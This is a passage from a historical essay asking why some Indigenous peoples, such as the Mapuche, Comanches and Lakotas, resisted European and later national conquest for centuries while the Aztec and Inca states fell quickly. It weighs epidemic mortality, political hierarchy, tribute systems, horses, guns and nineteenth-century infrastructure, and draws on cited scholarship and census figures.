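Isolation can also make later outbreaks worse, as Iceland shows. A people that goes forty years without smallpox avoids deaths in those years, but the generation born in that time has no immunity, so the next outbreak can infect almost everyone under forty. Fewer epidemics still give a population more time to recover between them, so isolation may help overall even when each outbreak is worse.

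Climate and food may have mattered as much as distance between camps. In Ecuador, lowlanders weakened by parasites and intestinal disease were more vulnerable to European infections than people in the highlands. The Mapuche lived in a cool country where malaria was unlikely to spread, and their livestock were food they could move out of danger. But the Itzá lived in a hot lowland forest, so a healthy climate cannot explain every long resistance.

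### How much lower mortality can explain

Lower mortality shifted the balance of power on the Missouri in the Lakotas' favour within a few years, and without it they might have remained east of the river for much longer. It does less to explain how they held off the United States, whose population was growing quickly.

The Comanches benefited more from delay. Their first recorded epidemic came about 75 years after Spaniards first wrote about them. By then they had horses, trading partners and control of the southern Plains. The epidemic may have killed a quarter of their people or, just as plausibly, half.

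Nobody knows how many people the Itzá lost in the sixteenth century, so their case could be strong evidence for or against the objection that the peoples who held out lost fewer lives to disease.

Lower mortality explains very little about how the Haudenosaunee and the Mapuche held out. The Mohawks lost about two-thirds of their people at the start of their rise, and their Wendat enemies, who may have lost a smaller share, did not survive as a confederacy. The Mapuche lost at least as large a share of their people as the highlanders of Peru and faced a standing Spanish army for most of a century. Dispersed settlement and freedom from forced labour may have saved many Mapuche lives, but at most about a quarter of their earlier population remained, and Spain still could not rule them.

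## Why did population loss not bring control?

A people that loses four-fifths of its members can still outnumber the army sent to rule it. The Mapuche are a useful example because estimates exist for both sides. Every figure is rough, so the calculations below are only an illustration.

Villalobos estimated that 570,000 people lived between the Itata and Bueno rivers before the Spanish invasion. If epidemics killed 80 per cent of them, his upper estimate, 114,000 remained. By Zapater's ratio, one person in five was a man who could fight. The Spanish frontier army had 1,500 places in 1621. The table uses that number in both columns so that only the population changes.

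| | Before the loss | After an 80% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 570,000 | 114,000 |
| Men who could fight | 114,000 | 22,800 |
| Fighting men per Spanish soldier | 76 | 15 |
| Levos of 1,500 to 3,000 people | 190–380 | 38–76 |
| Spanish soldiers per levo | 4–8 | 20–39 |

Valdivia's actual force in 1550 was much smaller, about 200 Spaniards, or one for every 570 fighting men. The figure of 22,800 is close to Juan Falcón's 1614 report that more than 20,000 free Mapuche could fight.

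Larger numbers did not guarantee victory. At Albarrada about 5,000 Mapuche attacked a force of 1,500 Spaniards and Indigenous allies and lost badly. Numbers mattered more after a battle, when a governor had to make people stay, work and pay. If he had emptied every fort on the Biobío, he could have put 20 to 39 soldiers in each levo, facing 300 to 600 men who knew the country. The Mapuche would have had to lose almost 99 per cent of their people before the soldiers outnumbered Mapuche fighting men.

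A nation's size before an epidemic therefore matters as well as the percentage it lost. The Mandans lost over 90 per cent of their people in 1837, not much more than the Mapuche in this example, but they started with 1,600 people and had perhaps thirty fighting men left.

Populations recover slowly at the growth rates one might assume for the survivors. A population that loses a share d of its people and then grows at a yearly rate g takes ln(1/(1 − d)) ÷ ln(1 + g) years to return to its earlier size.

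| Share of people lost | Years to recover at 0.5% a year | Years to recover at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 139 | 70 |
| 80% | 323 | 162 |
| 90% | 462 | 231 |

If the Mapuche had lost 80 per cent of their population by 1600 and then grown by 1 per cent a year, they would have regained their old numbers in about 1762, so population recovery can't explain how they held Spain off in the seventeenth century. A faster-growing colony would also reduce its free neighbours' advantage in numbers. If the colony grew by 2 per cent a year and its neighbours by 1 per cent, that advantage would halve about every seventy years, even without another epidemic.

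The simplest explanation for long resistance, that there were too few colonists to occupy the land, fits only some cases. It fits New France, whose soldiers burned Haudenosaunee towns and went home. Elsewhere, equally small numbers of Europeans ruled much larger populations. Spain governed Mexico in 1570, when there were about 165 Indigenous people for every European, according to Livi Bacci's figures.

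### The quick conquests

Heavy losses were too common to explain which peoples were conquered quickly. Newson writes in *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* that by the end of the colonial period every Indigenous group that had met Europeans was less than half its former size. That is too sweeping, since the Navajo population grew, but it holds for most of the peoples who were conquered within a few years and most of those who held out for generations.

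The Taíno of Hispaniola fell first. They lived under several chiefs, none of whom ruled the whole island. In 1503 the Spanish governor, Nicolás de Ovando, invited many of the chiefs to a meeting in the west of the island, where his men killed them, some by burning. He later hanged Anacaona, the most important chief there. Colonists divided the villagers among themselves and sent them to dig for gold.

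This happened before the first known smallpox outbreak in the Caribbean, and Spanish rule on Hispaniola caused much of the population loss there rather than resulting from it. The Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion* contrasts the extinction of Native communities in the Caribbean with the more than twenty Maya groups that survive today. Even on Hispaniola, the chief Enriquillo rebelled in 1519 and held out in the Bahoruco mountains until 1533, when Spain made peace and recognised his followers' freedom.

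The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years after Cortés landed in Mexico. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards besieged it, alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs.

Smallpox had reached the city in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. Historians disagree about how many others died. Francis Brooks described the outbreak as mild, saying it did not kill a third or half of the Aztecs. McCaa disputes this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest of Mexico*, drawing on the Spanish and Nahuatl sources. In either case, the epidemic alone does not explain why one side won, because the empire either fell without a demographic disaster or fell in one that also struck Spain's allies. Smallpox did kill Maxixcatzin, one of the lords of Tlaxcala, which was allied with Spain.

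In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the emperor Atahualpa. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many of the empire's subjects wanted to be rid of one Inca faction or all of them. Thousands of Cañari warriors marched on Quito with the Spanish commander.

The Incas also learned quickly. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books on the conquests, cites R. Alan Covey's evidence that they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. They besieged Cuzco in 1536. An Inca government survived in the forested mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572, so the conquest of Peru took forty years.

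*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by Matthew Restall, was first published in 2003 and has since appeared in a new edition. Restall argues that the conquistadors were free agents whom later writers wrongly described as royal soldiers. Some were women, a significant number were Black Africans, and many more were Indigenous. He also rejects the "myth of completion", the belief that Spain finished its conquest in the sixteenth century, and disputes that Indigenous societies collapsed afterward. He still gives disease a large part in the conquest, along with Indigenous disunity and steel swords.

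Restall's argument resolves part of the puzzle. Comparing the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521 with the end of Mapuche independence in 1883 means comparing the capture of a city with the occupation of a country. Guatemala is a fairer comparison. The Kaqchikel Maya there joined the Spaniards in the 1520s, then rose against them, and rebelled again between 1533 and 1535.

But even with the dates corrected, some of the difference remains. Spain was collecting tribute and labour across central Mexico within a generation. *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars, 2021) explains that it did so by taking over an existing system. Communities there already sent tribute to the Aztecs, and the Crown fitted its encomiendas to those arrangements. Local Indigenous lords collected the taxes, and Spaniards took a share.

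### A ruler to capture

The usual explanation for long resistance by decentralised polities is that the invaders had no ruler to capture. The career of the Spaniard Martín García Óñez de Loyola fits this explanation well. In 1572 he captured Túpac Amaru, the last Inca ruler, and Vilcabamba's resistance ended. He later became governor of Chile, where the Mapuche had no equivalent ruler to capture, and they killed him at Curalaba.

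*Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions* (Arias and Girod, 2011) includes a statistical test. It divides the Americas into 454 territories, mostly present-day states and provinces, and scores each on how Indigenous leaders organised labour and collected tribute fifty years before the first European expedition. Territories with regular labour drafts and tribute sent to an outside ruler count as highly hierarchical, and those with neither organised labour nor regular tribute count as low.

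| Territories | Average years from first expedition to settlement |
|---|---|
| High hierarchy | 22 |
| Medium hierarchy | 89 |
| Low hierarchy | 167 |
| With minerals | 51 |
| Without minerals | 111 |

The pattern remained when Arias and Girod accounted for area, altitude, latitude, distance from Europe, natural resources and the nationality of the expedition. Each step up in hierarchy multiplied the chance of settlement in a given year by about 2.6.

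One explanation uses a model of bargaining between colonists and Indigenous leaders. Suppose the leaders keep a share α of what their people produce, and colonists who defeat them have a probability π of catching them. If the colonists remove the leaders, they lose a share φ of production that only those leaders could collect. The model gives the colonists π(α − φ/2) of everything produced. In a hierarchical state with α = 0.4, π = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, they get 31.5 per cent. Among a mobile people with α = 0.1, π = 0.2 and the same φ, they get 1 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why colonists would go to the hierarchical state first and negotiate with its lords.

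The test has serious weaknesses as a way to explain resistance. A territory counts as settled when a governor or mayor arrives, which can be long before anyone has effective control. Spain had a fort at Valdivia in the 1640s while the surrounding country remained free. Some delays also reflect a lack of interest in settling the land. The longest, 360 years, was in Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of the continent.

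Arias and Girod had not yet controlled for population, and hierarchical states also had dense populations of farmers, whose labour was worth more to a conqueror. In their model, they also assume that colonists win every battle. They claim in a footnote that no Indigenous group kept its authority by defeating the colonists, but the Mapuche and the Pueblos did.

Several cases contradict the simple argument that peoples without a single ruler were harder to conquer. Neither the Pueblo towns before Po'pay nor the Picunche of central Chile had a common ruler, yet Spain ruled both. The Itzá had a king and a capital but were among the last Maya to fall. Disi Pavlic similarly objects that most tribal societies did not hold out as the Mapuche did.

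A better explanation is that invaders needed people who could supply other people's labour, and workers who could not easily leave. In a later version of their paper, Arias and Girod (2012) say that Cortés replaced the top of the Aztec hierarchy and kept most of the rest. Farmers in central Mexico seldom fled for long, because they depended on their land and on specialised skills. The Pueblos had no emperor, but soldiers could seize their fixed towns, fields and stored maize. A Mapuche family, by contrast, could move its animals into the hills. In 1569 the governor of Chile wrote to the king that he had sent priests and Mapuche envoys to offer pardons, and that the Mapuche had threatened to eat the Spaniards or drive them out.

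### Labour that died with the people

Most conquistadors paid their own way and expected to live off Indigenous labour. Epidemics killed the people whose work was supposed to repay them, along with many auxiliaries. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* follows 1,093 Mexican settlements from the time of the conquest. Their average population fell by 95 per cent, from 2,377 to 128, by 1646. By 1790, 36 per cent of the settlements had disappeared, although 13 per cent ended the colonial era larger than they had started.

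On a frontier, epidemic losses could make an invasion weaker and less profitable. In Chile, where disease kept killing the colony's Indigenous workers, colonists raided the free Mapuche for slaves, which prolonged the war.

The best evidence against this mechanism comes from central Mexico. Garfias and Sellars (2017) argue that the population collapse there reduced the threat of rebellion and left encomienda holders with less income to defend. The Crown could then replace them with corregidores, salaried officials who collected taxes directly for the king. This change came sooner in districts where the population fell faster. In Yucatán, where Indigenous communities remained relatively dense, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century.

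Overwork under the encomienda also killed people, so Spanish rule could have caused depopulation rather than the reverse. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for deaths that Spanish policy had not caused. They used cocoliztli, a disease that rodents or salmonella may have spread. It tended to break out when heavy rain followed a severe drought, a pattern recorded in tree rings. Districts with this weather lost more people and came under direct royal rule sooner, which supports the view that depopulation helped the Crown.

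This is strong evidence that mass death can strengthen a government that already has courts, tax collectors and local lords on its side. But because central Mexico's rulers had already lost their war, it doesn't show that mass death can create such a government where there is none.

Deaths made conquest less rewarding only in colonies that depended on Indigenous labour. Spaniards who lived from tribute lost income when Indigenous people died. English farmers in New England, however, wanted empty fields, so the epidemic of 1616 made Patuxet more useful to them.

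### Horses, guns and rival empires

Defenders who survived the first attacks could learn from them. Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, argues in *Power over Peoples* (2010) that a weapon's value depends on the environment and on how opponents respond. Spanish cavalry had a great advantage over foot soldiers on open ground in Mexico and Peru, but lost much of it against the Mapuche and the Plains peoples once they rode horses too. Climate also limited European equipment. Disi Pavlic notes that Spaniards in hot, humid forests gave up gunpowder and steel armour, and some wore Aztec padded cotton instead.

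*Rebel Horsemen of the Americas* (2009), a post on Cambridge University Press's blog, describes how Mapuche horsemen came to have more horses than the colonists. Horses captured by the Mapuche spread east through low mountain passes to the Pampas, where they multiplied. The Pehuenches, a people of the Andes, later traded large numbers back to Chile. The Spaniards in Chile could not replace their horses as easily because they had no access to the Pampas.

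Mapuche cavalry was probably not the decisive military advantage described in the post, since it still lost at Albarrada. The first Mapuche victories did not depend on cavalry either, because the men who killed Valdivia in 1553 fought mainly on foot. They had needed only about three years to learn to beat horsemen. The Incas had four years between Atahualpa's capture and the siege of Cuzco, but did not manage it. Time to learn seems to have helped most when people also had land where the Spanish could not tax them or burn their food every season.

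Rival empires could supply the guns that the Haudenosaunee and Comanches could not make. The Mapuche case suggests that such suppliers were not essential, since the Mapuche had only brief contact with the Dutch and used few guns but stayed independent longest. The evidence that rival suppliers mattered is stronger for the Haudenosaunee, who lost their independence only 24 years after Britain removed the French from Canada, although the American Revolution and the arrival of large numbers of settlers came in the same period.

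The political scientist J. C. Sharman puts less weight on weapons. In *Myths of military revolution* he disputes the theory that constant war in Europe produced armies and tactics that could conquer other continents. Most overseas expeditions lacked the defining features of those new armies. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states.

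Spain's allies at Tenochtitlan fit the first half of that argument, and its presents to Comanche leaders and meetings with the Mapuche fit the second. But Sharman treats the Americas as a special case because of disease, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of his *Empires of the Weak*. The review adds that even there, control took decades or centuries after the first victories.

### Silver and the Chichimeca War

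Spain persisted longest where it expected a good return. In Arias and Girod's data, colonists settled territories with minerals sixty years sooner on average than territories without them. Poor returns help explain why Spain left the Itzá alone for so long. They explain the Mapuche case less well, because the land around Concepción had gold and the Crown paid for an army there for most of a century.

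Rough country protected people best when outsiders had little to gain by entering it. The historian Alistair Hennessy observes that centralised farming empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. His comparison combines differences in terrain and political organisation, since the nomads and forest peoples usually had difficult terrain as well as fewer rulers.

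The Chichimeca War helps separate reward from the other causes. "Chichimecas" was a general name for several mobile peoples who lived on the dry plains and mountains north of the old Aztec Empire. They had no tribute system for Spain to take over. But in 1546 Spaniards found silver at Zacatecas, in the middle of their territory, and the mines needed food, tools and workers from the south.

From about 1550, Chichimeca archers attacked the wagon trains and ranches along the roads. Spain built small forts, armed the convoys and brought in Indigenous auxiliaries from central Mexico. Soldiers were poorly paid and could earn more by selling captives, so some attacked peaceful camps, which gave more people a reason to fight. Slave raiding had the same effect in Chile.

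In the later 1580s the viceroy, the Marquis of Villamanrique, restricted slaving, freed captives and withdrew many of the soldiers. His officials negotiated with the main Chichimeca leaders and offered them food, clothing, land and farming tools, which cost the treasury less than the war had. Most of the fighting had stopped by about 1590.

The peace left the Chichimecas less free than the parlamentos left the Mapuche. In 1591 Spain moved some 400 Tlaxcalan families north to found farming towns, and friars opened missions nearby. Many Chichimecas settled there and gradually merged with their neighbours. The payments drew them into the colonial economy expanding around the mines. Spain gave presents to Mapuche leaders too, but had no comparable string of towns in the Araucanía.

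The Chichimecas were probably hard to defeat because they had little hierarchy, and Spain was unwilling to leave because of the silver. The war lasted forty years, much longer than the siege of Tenochtitlan but much shorter than the Mapuche resistance. Silver may not be the only reason the Chichimeca and Mapuche outcomes differed, since the Chichimecas were also far fewer.

### What the comparison can separate

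The next table sets the quick conquests beside the long resistances.

| People | Rulers with a tribute system | Indigenous allies of the invader | Arms from a rival empire | Precious metals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno | Local chiefs only | Few | No | Gold | Mostly under Spanish rule by about 1510 |
| Aztecs | Yes | Tlaxcalans and others | No | Gold and silver | Capital fell in 1521 |
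| Incas | Yes | Cañari and others | No | Gold and silver | Last Inca state fell in 1572 |
| Chichimecas | No | Tlaxcalans, Otomí and others | No | Silver | Payments ended most fighting by about 1590 |
| Itzá | King and governors | Few | No | None known | Independent until 1697 |
| Mapuche | No | Many, often unreliable | Brief Dutch contact | Gold | Independent until 1883 |
| Haudenosaunee | No | Allies of New France | Yes | None sought | Independent until about 1784 |
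| Comanches | No | Utes, Pueblos and others | Yes, through traders | None sought | Independent until 1875 |

The comparison best supports the view that Spain gained control by taking over existing tribute systems. This explains how so few Spaniards could govern central Mexico and the Andes, and why a similar number could win battles in Chile without governing the people they had beaten. The largest conquests required Indigenous allies, but Spain also had such allies against the Mapuche and the Chichimecas. Allies made the biggest difference where they helped Spain take over a state that could keep collecting tribute.

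The Taíno had no central state to capture, but gold, an early start and an island with few refuges seem to have been enough for Spain to conquer them. The Itzá had a court, but for most of the period Spain did not try hard to take it. These exceptions suggest that the reward determined whether an invader kept trying, while political organisation affected how much control an early victory brought.

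Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of several mechanisms that often occurred together. The peoples with strong rulers also had dense populations and large stores of food. Mobile peoples usually lived far from the colonies, which gave them more time to learn and made it harder to count their dead. The table also cannot show how much horses and guns helped the Comanches, because they acquired both while Spain was too weak to press them.

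Both American empires with large tribute systems lost most of their people, so no comparison within the Americas can show whether Spain would have kept control of them without that loss. Garfias and Sellars think colonial rule might have gone very differently if Indigenous populations had survived and the danger of rebellion had stayed high.

Asia's great states, like those of Mexico and Peru, had rulers and taxes that an invader might have taken over, but they had not lost nine-tenths of their people to new diseases. According to Asian Review of Books, until well into the eighteenth century Europeans in most places outside the Americas held at best some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it. This suggests that depopulation helped Spain keep Mexico and Peru, even though it was not enough to subdue the Mapuche. The comparison is only partial, however, because the Asian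 states also had cavalry, steel and gunpowder before the Europeans arrived.

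## What ended Mapuche, Comanche and Lakota independence in the nineteenth century?

The last free Comanche bands surrendered in 1875 and most of the free Lakotas in 1877. Chile completed its occupation of the Araucanía in 1883. By then the Comanches and Lakotas had lived with European diseases for about a century and the Mapuche for more than three centuries, so the arrival of disease cannot explain why all three lost their independence within eight years of one another.

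Spain needed a new road and a war galley to take Nojpeten in 1697. The nineteenth-century republics could build on a far larger scale, and they wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it.

### Chile decides to take the Araucanía

Chilean farmers moved south before the army did. Colonists had been acquiring land south of the Biobío River since the late eighteenth century, sometimes by fraud. From 1848, the gold rushes in California and Australia created a market for Chilean wheat, which stayed profitable after those markets closed. By 1860, colonists held most of the land between the Biobío and Malleco rivers.

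In 1859 Mapuche fighters attacked the new settlements. According to Guevara's *Ocupación de la Araucanía* (2003), a history that dates from about 1900, this convinced the government that it had to occupy a territory that sheltered rebels and lay outside its sovereignty. In October 1861 the army officer Cornelio Saavedra proposed moving the line of forts south to the Malleco, selling the state's land behind it, and bringing in colonists. A council of senior officers opposed the advance, as did the interior minister, who put the cost at up to 500,000 pesos. Saavedra promised to do it for a quarter of that, and the president backed him.

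Saavedra began with methods Spain had used. He paid friendly chiefs between 6 and 20 pesos a month, and one of them, Manuel Nampai, gave him land for a fort at Mulchén. In December 1862 he marched 800 men to Angol, the site of one of the seven cities Spain had lost around 1600. Fifteen river boats carried their food and building materials.

Saavedra's aim was new, however. Perucci González (2024), in *El ciclo táctico diplomático chileno-wenteche (arribano) de 1864-1867*, describes an older "colonial pact" in which war and parlamentos alternated without destroying either side's authority. The Chilean state broke with this pact by seeking Mapuche submission and land. About a thousand Mapuche came to the parlamento Saavedra called in 1867, where he told them he was going to fortify the Malleco.

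Mangiñ was the most influential chief of the Arribanos, a Mapuche alliance near the Andes. Before he died in 1860, he reportedly told his sons not to surrender, because the Chileans would steal their land and enslave their children.

### Forts, roads and telegraph

The army advanced to the Malleco River in 1868, the Traiguén in 1878 and the Cautín in 1881, according to Flores and Fabregat (2023) in *Organización sanitaria del Ejército del Sur en la ocupación de la Araucanía*. At each river it built a row of forts close enough to help one another. Farmers and traders settled behind the forts, and their harvests and markets made the next advance easier to supply.

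Mangiñ's son Quilapán went to war in 1868, and in one fight his side killed 23 of 28 soldiers. General José Manuel Pinto responded with expeditions from 1869 that burned houses and crops and drove off livestock. The Mapuche moved their families out of the way and refused battle, much as they had against Spanish columns.

León Salgado (2022), in *Los constructores de la pacificación*, argues that Pinto's raids achieved little and that construction won the war. By Saavedra's own count in 1871, ten years of work had secured 1.1 million hectares, founded 23 posts, and produced 229 kilometres of cart road and over a kilometre of bridges. Private contractors brought telegraph equipment to the frontier in 1870 and soon linked the forts along the Malleco. The army's engineers, never more than fifteen, planned much of the work, and ordinary soldiers did much of the labour.

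Winter weather undid some of the army's work every year. In August 1879 floodwater rose a metre and a half up the barracks wall at Lumaco and stayed there for two days, while soldiers rescued the stores by boat. The army repaired the damage and stayed, which Spanish garrisons had rarely had the money, roads or nearby farms to do.

León Salgado probably gives the engineers too much credit. He writes for the Chilean army's military history academy, relies heavily on officers' reports, and deliberately leaves out the army's diplomacy. Yet he acknowledges that Saavedra used a conflict among the Mapuche to establish the fort at Lumaco. Pinto's raids also did more damage than the lack of battles suggests, contributing to a famine in the winter of 1869, when smallpox was also spreading. Many families could neither sow nor harvest for almost three years. Quilapán tried to make peace in 1870 and again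 in March 1871.

Weapons had also changed. In the summer of 1871, Quilapán attacked the Malleco line with a large force that included men from across the Andes. The Chilean cavalry had just replaced its muzzle-loading rifles with Spencer carbines, which could fire seven rounds before reloading. This made the old Mapuche tactic of charging while soldiers reloaded nearly suicidal, and the attack failed.

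The railway came too late to explain most of the Chilean conquest. Antivil Marinao (2017) ranks it with the forts and the division of rural land among the main constructions of the occupation, and *Estado, ferrocarril y territorio* (Fuentes-Hernández, Barría-Catalán and Flores-Chávez, 2024) treats it as a government strategy for occupying the region. From 1876, trains could carry troops and supplies to Angol, at the edge of the free territory, but the army still depended on carts farther south. The Malleco viaduct, which helped Chile settle the region and sell its wheat, belongs to a phase that Fuentes Hernández and Barría Catalán date to 1883–1891, after the conquest.

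### The rising of 1881

Fighting almost stopped between 1871 and 1880. Then Chile sent troops north for the War of the Pacific against Peru and Bolivia, and the Mapuche noticed the garrisons shrinking. In 1880 soldiers killed the chief Domingo Melín and some of his relatives while taking him to stand trial. Nearly a thousand warriors attacked Traiguén in response.

Chile defeated Peru's army outside Lima in January 1881 and within weeks turned south to Mapuche territory. On 2 February it hired the businessman José Bunster to feed about 2,000 men on the new frontier line for 25 centavos per man per day. The interior minister, Manuel Recabarren, led a column to the Cautín River and founded Temuco that month. Mapuche chiefs asked him to stop at the river, but he told them that Chile was occupying the whole territory.

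Warriors soon destroyed a convoy, killing more than forty guards and 96 sick and wounded soldiers. The army burned over 500 houses. In March the chiefs agreed on a general rising for 5 November and brought in groups that had never fought Chile before. As in New Mexico in 1680, the plan went wrong just before the date. One party attacked two days early, and settlers across the region took shelter in the forts.

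The Mapuche overran only one town, Imperial. They had destroyed Spain's cities around 1600 partly by isolating them and winning over their Indigenous allies, but this time several Mapuche leaders fought for Chile. Among them was another Venancio Coñoepán, who had asked Recabarren to go no further. Attackers with lances and few guns could not dislodge soldiers from Temuco or the fort at Ñielol, and the rising collapsed within days. By one count, more than 700 Mapuche died.

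The Chilean army extended the telegraph to Temuco by January 1882. On New Year's Day 1883 Chile refounded Villarrica, another of the seven lost cities, and the occupation was formally complete.

Historians disagree about how violently Mapuche independence ended. Vergara and Mellado quote Sergio Villalobos's view that skirmishes, threats and well-meant parlamentos ended it, and that centuries of frontier contact had already integrated the two societies. They contrast this with the work of Leonardo León Solís. Villalobos is right that there were few large battles, but burning a family's crops could also kill, and the rising of 1881 makes it doubtful that the Mapuche felt integrated.

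### War on both sides of the Andes

The Mapuche had long used the Pampas as a refuge and a source of cattle. The chief Calfucurá, born in the Araucanía, crossed the Andes around 1830 and built a network of alliances based at Salinas Grandes, a salt-producing district west of Buenos Aires. Riders drove captured cattle about a thousand kilometres to the Andean passes and sold them in Chile for weapons, food and alcohol.

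Argentina first tried to block that traffic. In the 1870s its war minister, Adolfo Alsina, had a long trench dug across the Pampas, which slowed raiders escaping with herds. His successor, Julio Argentino Roca, wanted to take the land. In 1878 the Argentine Congress funded his campaign largely by selling the territory before the army had taken it, and the following year about 6,000 soldiers advanced to the Río Negro. Roca's forces reported killing some 1,300 fighting men and capturing over 10,000 other people. Later expeditions reached the Andes. Calfucurá's son Manuel Namuncurá surrendered in 1884, and the last major chief, Sayhueque, surrendered in early 1885.

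Many captives ended up in army camps, on the prison island of Martín García or in the sugar province of Tucumán, and smallpox spread in all three settings. In the 1790s some peoples of the Pampas already understood how the disease passed between people and used quarantine against it, but prisoners could not choose to live apart from the sick.

The two wars reinforced each other. During Pinto's campaigns, families could hide in the mountains, and the Pehuenches of the Andes helped the Arribanos get cattle from the Pampas. By 1880, refugees were instead fleeing Argentina for Araucanía, which Chile was about to occupy. In 1882, Chile built forts in the high valleys to control the crossings. Within about four years, the Mapuche lost their refuge, their reinforcements and the cattle trade.

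Rivalry between Chile and Argentina did not help the Mapuche as rivalry between France and Britain had helped the Haudenosaunee. Argentine troops entered the valley of Lonquimay, which Chile also claimed, and their progress gave Chile a reason to hurry. Neither government needed Mapuche trade enough to arm the Mapuche against the other. The nearest thing to a foreign backer was Orélie-Antoine de Tounens, a Frenchman who proclaimed himself king of the Araucanía. Chile arrested him in January 1862 and expelled him. He returned a few years later and promised Quilapán weapons, but no French army came.

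### Smallpox and the occupation

Fabregat (2024) argues in *Enfermedad y muerte en la Araucanía* that independence protected the Mapuche from smallpox. In his account, the disease had almost disappeared from the Araucanía after the outbreaks of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and military occupation made it epidemic again.

The second half of the argument is stronger than the first. Troops, refugees and new towns made infection more likely, and doctors recorded civilian and Indigenous cases inside the Araucanía in 1881. But Fabregat himself describes an epidemic around 1788 that crossed the Biobío and killed a "frightful" number of Indigenous people. *Enfermedad y daño* (Jiménez and Alioto, 2014) examines another outbreak south of the river in 1791. The Mapuche were independent during both outbreaks, so independence did not keep the disease out, though it may have reduced how often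 it arrived.

Nobody knows how many Mapuche died of smallpox during the conquest, because army hospitals recorded only soldiers on campaign and later health officials concentrated on the towns. Chile's 1907 census counted about 100,000 Mapuche, so the American writer Ward Churchill cannot be right in claiming that war, disease and famine reduced them from half a million to 25,000 in a generation.

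Smallpox also killed many Chileans, but Chile could replace its losses more easily than the Mapuche could. In 1872 Chile's hospitals and isolation wards admitted 14,222 smallpox patients, and 44 per cent of them died. The number of people vaccinated each year rose from about 38,000 in 1857 to 170,000 in 1872, but that was still less than a tenth of the population.

Survivors often went hungry. Chile confined the Mapuche to nearly 3,000 reservations totaling about 500,000 hectares, or five hectares for each person counted in 1907. That was too little land for families who had lived by herding to continue doing so.

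### The Comanches and the bison

Disease did more to weaken the Comanches than the Mapuche in the nineteenth century. Smallpox struck in 1848, and in 1849 migrants bound for California brought cholera, which killed within days and spread through water that people and animals shared. The southern bands lost two of their main leaders, Santa Anna and Old Owl, and many survivors moved away or joined other bands. Estimates of the total Comanche population fall from around 20,000 in the 1840s to perhaps 10,000 in the mid-1850s, and to 5,000 or fewer by the late 1860s.

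Hunger was already part of the problem, as a long drought had begun in the mid-1840s and the bison herds had shrunk. The historian Dan Flores has argued that drought, competition from horses, cattle diseases and Indigenous hunting for the market had all reduced the southern herds before white hide hunters arrived.

The Comanches recovered ground in the 1860s while the federal army was occupied with the Civil War. Though they numbered a few thousand, they could still hold a large territory, and their raids helped push back the line of settlement in parts of Texas by 100 kilometres or more.

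The army returned, and the settler population kept growing. The United States census gives these figures, rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Place | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 213,000 | 604,000 | 819,000 | 1,592,000 |
| Kansas | No census | 107,000 | 364,000 | 996,000 |
| Nebraska | No census | 29,000 | 123,000 | 452,000 |
| Dakota Territory | No census | 5,000 | 14,000 | 135,000 |

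Around 1871, tanners began buying bison hides in bulk for industrial leather, including belts to drive factory machinery. A railway reached Dodge City, Kansas, in 1872, so hunters could ship hides straight from the Plains. Colonel Richard Dodge estimated that people killed nearly 4.4 million bison on the southern Plains between 1872 and 1874, and that Indigenous hunters killed a little over a quarter of them. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the animals, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse unsigned.

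That June several hundred Comanches, Kiowas and Cheyennes attacked a hunters' post at Adobe Walls in the Texas Panhandle. Fewer than thirty hunters held them off with long-range rifles. The army then sent five columns into the region from different directions. On 28 September Colonel Ranald Mackenzie surprised several camps in Palo Duro Canyon. His men killed few people, but they burned the lodges and winter food, captured about 1,400 horses and shot most of them.

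Without horses or food, the bands could not hunt or move fast enough to avoid the next army column. They went to the reservation over the winter, and Quanah Parker's people were among the last to surrender, in June 1875. Officials there counted about 1,600 Comanches.

The Comanche case best supports the view that depopulation decided the outcome. If about one person in five could fight, the Comanches had some 320 fighting men left, compared with 8,000 a century earlier, when they numbered 40,000. The United States Army had only about 25,000 soldiers in 1874 and would have found 8,000 mounted Comanches a formidable enemy.

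A larger nation would have fought harder in 1874, but it would also have gone hungry sooner. At the common estimate of six or seven bison per person each year, 40,000 people would have needed around 260,000 animals annually, while white hunters were killing about a million a year.

### The Lakotas after the Little Bighorn

The Lakotas lost their independence without a comparable fall in numbers. Cholera and smallpox reached them around 1850 too, but the historian Kingsley Bray estimates that their population grew for much of the nineteenth century. There were perhaps 15,000 Lakotas in the 1870s.

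The Lakota beat the United States in Red Cloud's campaigns of 1866 to 1868, and the government abandoned its forts on the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, it recognised a large Lakota reservation that included the Black Hills. Giving up the forts mattered less to the government than it would have a few years earlier, because the first railway across the continent was nearly finished and would open other routes to Montana.

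In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, a year after a financial panic had left many Americans out of work. Thousands of miners moved in. The Lakotas refused to sell the hills, and the government ordered those living off the reservation to report to its agencies by 31 January 1876 or face the army.

The first large battles went badly for the soldiers. On 17 June Lakota and Cheyenne fighters stopped General George Crook's column on Rosebud Creek. Eight days later Custer led about 600 men of the Seventh Cavalry towards a camp of several thousand people on the Little Bighorn River. He divided his regiment before he knew the size of the camp. More than 260 of his men died, including everyone in the five companies he led himself.

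Archaeologists have matched cartridge cases from the battlefield to the guns that fired them. Many of the Lakotas and Cheyennes had repeating rifles, the kind of weapon that had helped Chile against Quilapán, while the cavalry carried single-shot carbines. The Lakotas had traded for their repeaters but could not manufacture the ammunition.

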